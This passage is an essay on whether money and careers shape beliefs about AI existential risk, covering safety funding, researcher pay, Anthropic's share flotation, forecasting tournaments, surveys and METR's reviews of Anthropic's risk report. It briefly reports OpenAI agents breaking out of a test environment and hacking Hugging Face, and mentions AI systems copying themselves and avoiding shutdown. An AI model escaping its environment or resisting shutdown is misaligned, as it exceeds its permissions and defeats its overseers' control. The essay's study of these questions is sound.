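In a 2023 forum post, Ben Smith estimated that around $10 billion in total was available for alignment research, to be spent over many years, while investors and large companies planned to put $50 billion into AI that year alone. He also noted that OpenAI and DeepMind had both begun with a mission to build safe AI and had moved towards making a profit. He knew of no organisation that had started with capabilities research and moved towards safety.

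Most of the $50 billion was for computers, staff and products, and nobody needed an opinion about extinction to receive it. Political donors are more directly interested in what people believe. Leading the Future, a super PAC meant to discourage politicians from regulating AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that another group, which Sacks supports, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections.

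Donors who wanted more regulation soon caught up. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour AI safety became a major source of campaign money. They write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. By then, AI companies were funding both sides. Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, found that two AI super PACs had spent money on the race of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who wants to regulate AI. One, which she describes as backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, spent $6.3 million opposing him, and the other, backed by Anthropic, spent about $3.5 million supporting him.

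### The argument about MIRI's pay

Companies sometimes answer their critics. In November 2025 the three founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a detailed attack on the case for alarm (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They argue that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares built their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on parables and on a theory that no evidence could refute. When someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, much of the discussion was about money.

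Nick Laing, a reader, said he found the essay's arguments reasonable but could hardly read them in good faith, because the Mechanize founders' business depended on speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard, who had suggested reposting the essay, answered that the same accusation could be made against MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Bouchard said both would probably be out of work if they announced that extinction risk was extremely low, and thought they were in a worse position than the Mechanize founders because few employers would want someone whose experience was in warning about AI. The founders could use their technical skills in safety work if they changed their minds.

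A former MIRI intern disagreed with most of this. The intern had earned almost as much as Soares, for work the intern called unproductive, and thought neither salary was high for the AI industry. OpenAI was offering new researchers on its Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks from the company's models, between $310,000 and $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, paid senior researchers up to $450,000. Someone with Yudkowsky's twenty years of experience might reasonably earn $600,000. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, by contrast, would probably become a billionaire if his company succeeded.

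The intern also doubted that MIRI would lose its donors if Yudkowsky became less worried. If he decided that extinction was unlikely but wanted to work on a subtler problem, such as whether AI systems would respect human rights in a million years, people who shared his outlook would probably keep donating. Another commenter pointed out that Soares used to be an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily return to the industry.

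These replies compare MIRI with AI companies, which one commenter thought was too generous. The comparison is fair only for people who could get a job at an AI company, and not everyone at MIRI or similar organisations could. Very few charities in other fields can pay interns at a rate of more than $200,000 a year to think about a problem. Someone with strong views about AI, in either direction, can earn far more than someone with equally strong views about malaria or factory farming.

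This objection seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, but it changes what the money rewards.

Someone who thinks AI will hardly matter can't earn these salaries on either side. Yudkowsky and Barnett both think AI will transform the world, but they disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe. So the pay gives people a reason to believe that AI is important, and a weaker reason to believe that it is deadly.

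Barnett himself joined the discussion and said he thought it very unlikely that money had influenced Yudkowsky, who could easily earn as much elsewhere. He conceded that the suspicion was more plausible in his own case, but said he had formed his views before he could profit much from them, and that writing essays was a poor way to get rich compared with working on his company. He thought people get their views far more from their friends and colleagues than from their financial interests. Many billionaires, for instance, call for higher taxes, which costs them little because one person's advocacy will hardly ever change the law.

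The tax example doesn't fit either man very well. A billionaire who calls for higher taxes can keep the same business and friends, but Barnett could hardly run Mechanize while campaigning to stop AI, and Yudkowsky could hardly lead MIRI's campaign while dismissing the danger. Another commenter noticed a different gap in Barnett's defence. Barnett had given good reasons to think he wasn't lying, but motivated reasoning is mostly self-deception, and people will give up a lot of money to keep a flattering story about themselves.

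Barnett thinks peers shape beliefs more than money does, which agrees with what Agarwalla saw among newcomers to longtermism. Even if Barnett is right, the field could still be biased. Halving MIRI's salaries would then do little to change what its staff believe, but a year working among people who disagree with them might do more.

### What a researcher gives up

In his 2023 post, Smith tried to calculate whether a self-interested researcher would choose safety work. He started from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Smith used $6.5 million, which is the value if people will typically pay $650 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

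Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that her work will reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points. On average, she lowers her own chance of dying by 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. That is worth 0.25% of $6.5 million to her, or $16,250. (Smith wrote "by 5%", but his sum works only if he meant percentage points. If he meant a twentieth of the 20% risk in his example, the answer would be $3,250.)

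Smith thought AI researchers might value their lives five times as much as the average person does, because they earn more, which would raise the figure to $81,250. He then supposed that a researcher cares about 150 people she knows and values each of their lives at a tenth of her own. At the ordinary value of a life, protecting them is worth another $243,750 to her.

He compared these benefits with the pay she would give up. The table adds a comparison based on the newer salaries from the argument about MIRI, using the top of each range and counting the intern's guess of $500,000 in OpenAI shares as a yearly amount.

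| Choice | Lower pay | Higher pay | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate school or a software job (2023) | $35,000 | $123,000 | $440,000 |
| Independent alignment work or a capabilities job (2023) | $90,000 | $250,000 | $800,000 |
| METR or OpenAI's Preparedness team (2026) | $450,000 | $960,000 | $2.55 million |

In 2023 a researcher who cared a lot about her friends might just have broken even, but at the newer salaries she would not. Even if she valued her friends' lives at the higher rate, as well as her own, the total benefit would be about $1.3 million, roughly half of what she would lose. Smith's calculation strongly favours safety work only for someone who cares about strangers. If she valued all eight billion people as much as herself, at $20 million a life, the benefit would be $400 trillion. He thought few people care about others that much. The lower-paid job is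 therefore likely to select for people who are unusually altruistic or unusually worried.

The OpenAI job in the last row of the table is also a safety job, so the row shows what a researcher loses by working at a non-profit instead of a company, not by choosing safety over capabilities. Smith couldn't find separate salaries for safety and capabilities work, and admitted that his whole argument might depend on the difference. If a company pays both kinds of researcher equally, someone who wants a high salary and a clear conscience can join its safety team.

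That choice may still affect what she believes later. Smith warned that the border between safety and capabilities is blurry enough for people to do one while telling themselves they are doing the other. Guzey's friends in alignment persuaded him to leave the chess project because they thought it was on the wrong side of that border. A researcher earning $960,000 a year might have been harder to persuade.

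### What Anthropic's shares reward

Shares can now matter far more than salaries to safety researchers at AI companies. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. At that price its employees held about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of its 5,300 staff, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*.

The average is misleading because people who joined early own much more. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that about 600 early employees have more than $100 million each and that up to 2,800 have more than $10 million. That would leave at least 2,500 with less than $10 million, so the typical employee probably has around $10 million or a little less. These estimates cover all staff, and safety researchers may have more or less than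 their colleagues. The share price has also moved sharply since the first day.

Employees still have a financial reason to care about the company because they can't sell all their stock at once. Everyone except the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The value of the remaining stock, more than half of the total, would depend on the share price for longer.

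Anthropic's share price rewards a position between alarm and reassurance, that AI will be immensely powerful, that the dangers are real, and that a careful company can handle them. An investor who thought AI would never be powerful enough to threaten anyone would probably pay less for the shares, and a government that acted on the belief that nobody should build advanced AI would destroy much of the company's value. Many people at Anthropic held the middle position when their shares were worth very little, so the money can't fully explain it, but giving it up would now cost them a lot.

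Some people who are very worried about AI make the same criticism. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely concerned, but accuses the company of "tractability washing", which means making the problem look more solvable than it is. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he says that if Anthropic is building AI, it seems acceptable for anybody to build it. After the flotation, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety too.

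Some employees have left despite the money. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. On the day of the flotation, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. These cases show that some people can resist a large financial incentive, but not how many colleagues felt the same doubts and stayed, because people who talk themselves out of a doubt don't announce it publicly.

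Giving the money away does not fully remove the incentive. If an employee plans to spend $8 million on malaria nets, a fall in the share price means fewer nets, so even an unselfish person has a reason to want the company to do well. The seven founders' pledges, which could come to more than $100 billion, also depend on the share price for their value.

Much of this money may go to AI safety groups outside the companies. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has described giving away $360,000 after selling some of his OpenAI shares for the first time. Transformer quotes a forum commenter who predicts that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It says groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, will probably receive little. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the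 whole movement has grown too close to the companies.

The new donors could give safety groups a financial reason to reassure, the opposite of what Andreessen alleged. When the money came from a Facebook fortune, a safety group could call for an end to AI development without costing its donors much. If a group that depends on Anthropic shareholders did the same, it would be asking its donors to support a policy that could make them poorer. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives partly to avoid such conflicts. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although he expects new donors from the company.

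TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the problem that funding for AI investigators could shrink just when people most want an investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient. If groups like Redwood come to rely on donors with AI shares, their budgets will shrink whenever those shares fall, and a disaster caused by AI could well make them fall.

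### Doom as marketing

Another accusation is that AI executives talk about extinction because it helps them sell AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that this talk draws attention away from data centres and military uses while the executives get rich. Others think a product dangerous enough to end the world sounds impressive to customers, or that the companies want regulations only they can afford to follow. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of seeking such regulations. Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, thought Clark meant what he said.

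The journalist Garrison Lovely answered the marketing theory in 2024 by collecting statements by the heads of the biggest technology companies. If talk of extinction were good for business, most of them should have joined in. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Of the people then running the largest firms, only Elon Musk said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed a Californian bill that would have imposed safety rules on them, even though they supposedly wanted regulation.

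Lovely's evidence is strong against the idea that the whole industry plotted to exploit fear of AI, but weaker against the idea that a particular company did. Microsoft already had customers in 2015, while a start-up that needed investors and talented staff might have gained more from sounding important. One of Lovely's commenters suspected Sam Altman of using fear this way. In 2015, as he was founding OpenAI, Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world. By late 2023, when the company was far more valuable, he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. Lovely agreed that some people might have exploited the fear, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

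Alexander describes increasingly dire warnings from AI companies in autumn 2026, including proposals to coordinate a slowdown. If wealth had simply made executives more reassuring, they should have sounded calmer still by then. A cynic could attribute the warnings to greed too, since a slowdown might protect the companies already in front. But if greed can explain both the warnings and the reassurance, it doesn't help a listener decide which to believe.

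## Whether the belief came before the career

If someone feared existential risk years before being paid to work on it, the salary can't have created the fear. It may still have made the fear harder to give up, and the way to find out is to look at what the person did when they had a good reason to change their mind.

### Yudkowsky's two changes of mind

Guzey asks what would happen to Yudkowsky's career if AI turned out not to be an existential concern. Yudkowsky answered a similar question in the forum argument about MIRI's pay. He wrote that he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice, and that if he had to change course again, "history suggests that I would not be out of a job." The first change came in 2001, when he realised that alignment might need work and told the institute's main donor, who had been paying it to charge straight ahead with building AI. The second came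 in the early 2020s, when he declared that technical work on alignment would not finish in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the world.

The change in 2001 is hard to reconcile with Guzey's claim that people believe what they must believe. Yudkowsky was in his early twenties, and his year-old institute existed to bring about superintelligence quickly, because he expected it to be good for everyone. If Guzey were right, Yudkowsky should have kept believing that. Instead he told the person who was paying him that the plan might be dangerous. He did start worrying about AI after he had a career in it, but at the time that career depended on not worrying.

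The later change can't have been pleasant either, since he had to admit that about twenty years of research would not produce a solution in time.

Both times, though, he became more alarmed. Guzey asked about a change toward less alarm, and Yudkowsky's history has no example of one. His donor in 2001 wanted AI to be built and to go well, so paying someone to make it safe was a small step. MIRI now expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, according to *The Problem*, its introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Someone who gives money to MIRI today to help stop the race to superintelligence might not keep giving if MIRI decided the race was harmless.

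Yarrow Bouchard, who had brought up Yudkowsky's salary, said that MIRI's core views dated from about 2005 and did not change when deep learning, the method behind today's AI, succeeded. By this account, Yudkowsky has changed his strategy more than his beliefs. Keeping those beliefs would be a sign of rigidity only if the success of deep learning was good news. MIRI thinks it was bad news, because engineers train these systems without knowing what goals they will learn.

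### Did Bostrom recoil?

Guzey contrasts Yudkowsky with Nick Bostrom, who he says didn't centre his entire career on AI risk and has since "recoiled" from it. But Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about him, describes how he got the money by making his case to the university's fundraisers after learning that a rich donor named James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford. According to institute lore, the university seated the two men together at a dinner, where Bostrom talked about existential risk and transhumanism. The institute worked on other subjects besides AI, but running it for nineteen years counts as a career built around existential risk by almost any standard.

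Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other from transhumanist mailing lists in the 1990s, and Bostrom's best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), draws on Yudkowsky's work, so it is too simple to say that Bostrom taught Yudkowsky about the risk.

When Guzey wrote his essay, the best evidence that Bostrom had recoiled was his November 2023 interview with the website UnHerd. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary published soon afterwards, estimates that the first 80% of the interview was about existential risk. In the last 20%, Bostrom said it was unlikely but possible that people would become so worried that they never built AGI, which would be a tragedy. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if AI solved all their practical problems.

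Bostrom went further in the 2026 paper that favours speed. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Levy summarises its argument that a small chance of annihilation might be worth accepting because advanced AI might free people from a "universal death sentence", meaning that everyone now alive will otherwise die. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the paper finds that very long delays are rarely best, even for someone pessimistic about the risk.

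A small calculation shows how a pessimist could agree with that. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well and cured ageing. If there is a 90% chance that it kills everyone at once, they can still expect a tenth of 1,000 years, or 100, which is more than 40. Building it gives them a longer life on average unless the chance of disaster is above 96%. The calculation leaves out people who haven't been born yet, as does Bostrom's paper, although he spent much of his earlier career arguing that their loss is what makes extinction so terrible.

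Bostrom has changed what he is counting and become more cheerful in tone, but neither change means he thinks the risks are overblown. He told Levy that he is a "fretful optimist". According to the headline of Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he warns that the most advanced models are becoming capable of strategic thinking and starting to become situationally aware, which roughly means that a model can tell what it is and what is happening to it.

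The dates don't fit Guzey's argument either. Bostrom gave the UnHerd interview while he was still running an institute devoted to existential risk, so the job didn't stop him from saying that people might become too frightened. But Oxford had stopped the institute from hiring or raising money in 2020, so his job was already insecure, and that may have mattered.

### People who moved against their interests

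Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning. Since 2023 he has said several times that he came across the arguments about AI risk years earlier and mostly ignored them. He thinks this was partly because researchers want to feel good about their work and find it hard to accept that it might do terrible harm. ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, was much better than he had expected, and within months he was calling for a pause.

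Bengio's career can't have caused this belief, because everything he had achieved was a reason not to hold it. He has since built a second career in AI safety, chairing an international scientific report on the subject and, in 2025, founding LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer systems. These jobs might make it harder for him to change his mind back. But his story best supports Guzey in the years before 2023, when, by his own account, his position kept him from taking a danger seriously.

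Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared Bengio's prize for the same work, and all three had similar reasons to be proud of it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has usually put the chance that it will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, though Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. LeCun, who was running AI research at Meta, thought the chance was effectively zero. His employer might explain why he stayed calm, but Hinton worked for a similar company and left.

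Holden Karnofsky became worried about AI risk without having a career in it to protect. In 2012, when he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published a long critique of MIRI and declined to recommend it to donors. By 2016 he had changed his mind about AI, and Open Philanthropy, which he also ran, was making it a main cause. He did, however, have friends who worked on AI risk. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as two of OpenAI's researchers. His friends may have influenced him, or he may have got to know such people because he was already becoming interested in their subject.

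The founders of Mechanize moved in the opposite direction, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, to an AI company of their own. In the forum argument, Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, pointed out that since at least 2023 he had written hundreds of comments and posts doubting the arguments for AI risk and opposing a pause. He said that, as far as he could remember, he hadn't intended to start an AI company until very shortly before he did.

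If Barnett remembers correctly, his views did not come from Mechanize. He also expressed them publicly while donors who worried about AI provided much of his employer's funding, so that money did not force him to agree with the donors. But his later departure left the field with one fewer doubter.

Evan Hubinger stayed in safety work and became a senior employee at Anthropic, where he leads a team that studies alignment. In autumn 2026 he publicly backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The company was weeks away from selling its shares. Some readers saw his comments as a terrible public relations mistake, and others saw them as deliberate fear marketing.

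In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, Hubinger was writing about how AI systems could end up with goals that nobody gave them, so his worry did not come from Anthropic's salaries or shares. However, he did some of that work at MIRI. Finding out what he thought before anyone paid him to think about AI would mean looking further back, but few people leave a dated record of what they believed as students.

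These stories can disprove a claim that nobody changes their mind against their interest, but they can't show how often this happens, because the people who switch sides get the most attention in newspapers and forums.

### The forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues wrote up in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The tournament compared 80 specialists in existential risks, including people who worked on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate, with 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests about politics and world events.

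The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in a team made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, then in a mixed team, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive explanations. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 couldn't be checked in time to award prizes, so for the long-term questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

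The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist said 3%, about eight times as much. For nuclear weapons, the figures were 0.07% and 0.55%, a gap almost as large in proportion. But for natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, the two groups gave nearly the same figure, about 0.004%. Geologists and astronomers can count past eruptions and impacts, so both groups had data to use as well as their own judgement.

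Months of discussion barely narrowed the differences. This surprised the organisers, because people who exchange evidence and trust each other's reasoning should move closer together.

Many of the specialists also moved in the same social circles. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who distrusts the specialists can cite this difference, but it is equally consistent with people who were already worried seeking out others who took them seriously.

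In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts whose outcomes were by then known. Neither group had been clearly more accurate overall, and both had underestimated how fast AI would improve. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had expected in about 2030 and the superforecasters in about 2035. People who had done well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as people who had done badly.

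AI specialists did not overestimate AI's progress, which counts slightly against the idea that their careers make them exaggerate everything about AI. But a person can underestimate how well AI will do in mathematics contests and still overestimate existential risk.

### Eleven people on each side

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive experiment in spring 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly specialists, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, questioned experts and tried to work out exactly where they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

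The median worried person put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two groups changed by similar proportions when measured in odds, which account for a percentage point meaning much more at the bottom of the scale. The worried group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1 to 3 to 1 to 4, and the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth.

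Those changes are about the same size. If a career in the field had made the worried group stubborn, they should have moved less than the sceptics, but they moved slightly more. With 11 people on each side, the result could easily be due to chance, and specialists who agree to spend eight weeks with sceptics are probably more open-minded than most.

The two sides also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this would have closed only a small part of the gap. They agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a steep fall in human well-being, and the worried group saw a 40% chance.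 Much of their disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how well people would adapt to it. Several years later, the sceptics seem to have been wrong about the speed of progress, but we can't learn from the experiment how many of them have changed their estimates of the danger.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

Most AI researchers don't work on existential risk, so their opinions offer another comparison. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something as bad. Critics suspected that the wording had produced this answer. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that everyone who finished the survey answered two differently worded questions about such outcomes, and that the medians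 for four wordings were similar, three at 5% and one at 10%.

Changing the wording doesn't correct for people who refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, said he declined because many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. About 20,000 researchers received the invitation and around 14% answered. If sceptics were more likely to be put off by the questions, the survey overstates how worried the profession was.

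In June and July 2024, 4,260 researchers in 92 countries answered a University College London survey that included a much more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% wrote about existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), and 5% were most worried about hype.

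The researchers were also much more optimistic than the public. Some 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public the year before.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's interest in long-term dangers, and they criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as especially able to predict the future. But the two results can both be true. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, yet nearly all of them would have fire insurance. Similarly, a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction in some distant decade might still worry more about fake videos in this year's election. O'Donovan's team counted worries about alignment and control separately, and these made up another 4%.

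Their response rate was lower too, with about 5% of the 99,516 people contacted finishing the survey. The dates also matter, because these researchers answered before AI agents could do a full day's work on their own.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed the people due to attend, including many leaders of the field. The median estimate among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A reader pointed out that people who worry about AI's present-day harms were unlikely to attend an event with that name.

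| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors of AI research | 2023 | Extinction or something as bad, caused by AI | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| Guests at the summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

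Part of the rise down the table comes from differences in what the surveys asked and when. Disempowerment covers more than extinction, and AI improved a great deal between 2022 and 2026. But the guests at the summit are surely more worried than the average AI researcher, and the surveys don't show why.

### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose the median person who works on AI risk puts the chance of disaster at 20%, while equally capable engineers elsewhere put it at 2%. A survey can't show whether the AI risk workers already believed 20% when they applied, learned something alarming that the engineers don't know, or became more afraid by working in the field.

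In 2025 Severin Field came close to testing whether knowledge explains the gap by asking 111 AI experts which AI safety ideas they had heard of and what they thought of the usual arguments. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. The least worried experts tended to know the fewest AI safety ideas.

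Field's survey shows that knowledge and worry go together, but it does not show which comes first. Safety researchers may like the result because it suggests that people would worry more if they knew more. But someone who finds the subject silly has no reason to learn its vocabulary, so a lack of worry could also explain a lack of knowledge. Similarly, hardly anyone outside astrology can explain what a trine is, and astronomers would not start believing in astrology if they looked it up.

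A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum took an introductory course on AI safety before knowing much about AI, found it confusing and gave it the benefit of the doubt. After learning more about how AI works, they decided that the arguments didn't hold up. The commenter said that others on the course went on to look for jobs or grants in AI safety, some without much technical background, and did not seem open to objections. This is one unhappy student's impression, and when other people on the forum asked for the arguments against AI risk, the commenter mostly told them to find some themselves.

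Still, the story shows how a course can sort people, since those it convinces apply for jobs and the rest go back to what they were doing before. This sorting would happen even if the arguments were excellent, though more students would stay.

### A risk evaluator that found low risk

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so its staff's careers depend on AI being possibly dangerous. Anthropic wrote a report arguing that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers never intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low.

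They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

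About two weeks later, a second review reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people could handle. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data for this review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

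METR had plenty of material for calling the risk high, and it would have done so if people in these jobs had to believe in the threat at every moment. The good news also reached people who are frightened of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who has warned about AI for years, covered the October review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) under a heading that included both the criticism of the method and the low risk.

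A suspicious reader won't be very impressed, because METR risked little by saying this. Like the astronomers who stopped treating 2024 YR4 as a threat, its staff could dismiss one threat without dismissing the next. Anthropic will release stronger models, and a reviewer who says that the risk is low but the evidence is inadequate gives everybody a reason to pay for more reviews. Guzey's Department of X might say something similar.

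Anthropic also had some influence, and it had the opposite interest. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that the company could have vetoed the October review or blacked out any part of it. They say it removed nothing and none of their conclusions changed, though they made small wording changes after it commented. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason to be polite. So METR had one reason to sound alarmed and another to sound reassuring, and what it published is roughly what an honest evaluator with incomplete evidence would say. Finding out which reason mattered more would require comparing METR's verdicts with those of equally skilled reviewers who had neither.

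### A study that could tell them apart

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people for their estimates before they enter the field, while they work in it and after they leave. The table shows what they might find, using the made-up figures of 2% and 20%. The last row is for people whose job did not raise their estimate but has kept it from falling.

| What is going on | On applying | After three years in the job | Two years after leaving |
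|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people apply | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| People learn something alarming | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| The job creates the belief | 2% | 20% | Falling towards 2% |
| The job hardens the belief | 20% | 20%, despite good news | Falling |

Real people would not fit the rows so neatly. Someone who learns from a book that AI is dangerous and someone frightened by colleagues both raise their estimate of the risk from 2% to 20%, and only how their estimates change after they leave the job distinguishes them. Even that evidence is uncertain, because many people leave a field when they stop believing in it, so leaving would not be what lowered their estimates.

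Random assignment can help answer this question, as it did when Murrie's team randomly chose which side each forensic psychologist would work for. AI safety fellowships turn away many good applicants. If a funder drew lots among those who were nearly equal, the winners and losers would be equally worried on the day of the draw, but only the winners would get a career. A third group could get the same reading and teaching but no job, money or office. If this group became as alarmed as the fellows, knowledge would be the likely cause, but if only the fellows became that alarmed, the likely cause would be the career.

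The study would need many people because their initial estimates vary so much. If the odds people give typically differ from the average by a factor of five, a study with groups of 200 could reliably detect a career effect that multiplied the odds by about 1.6, enough to raise an estimate from 10% to 15%. It would probably miss a smaller effect. The researchers would also have to keep the answers secret from employers and ask everyone to assess the same new evidence each year, since hardened beliefs show only when people face evidence against them.

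Nobody seems to have published a study like this about existential risk, but the collapse of FTX in November 2022 provided part of what one would need. Its charitable fund stopped paying, and people with AI safety grants suddenly lost their income regardless of what they believed about AI. If anyone had recorded their estimates of AI risk the summer before, a second interview a year or two later would have shown whether those who had to find other work became less afraid than those who found another donor.

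## Effects on which research gets done

A career in existential risk can distort which research people do without making them exaggerate the threat. For example, an AI safety researcher who lost her grant when FTX collapsed could have changed her project to please a new donor without changing her beliefs. A survey of risk estimates would have missed this. Some of the people who complain about this kind of distortion are more worried about AI than most of their colleagues.

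### Searching where the light is

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who prefers physics-style theory to experiments on today's models, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a gloomy assessment of his own field. It opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers do the same, choosing problems they can make progress on over problems that humanity's survival is likely to depend on.

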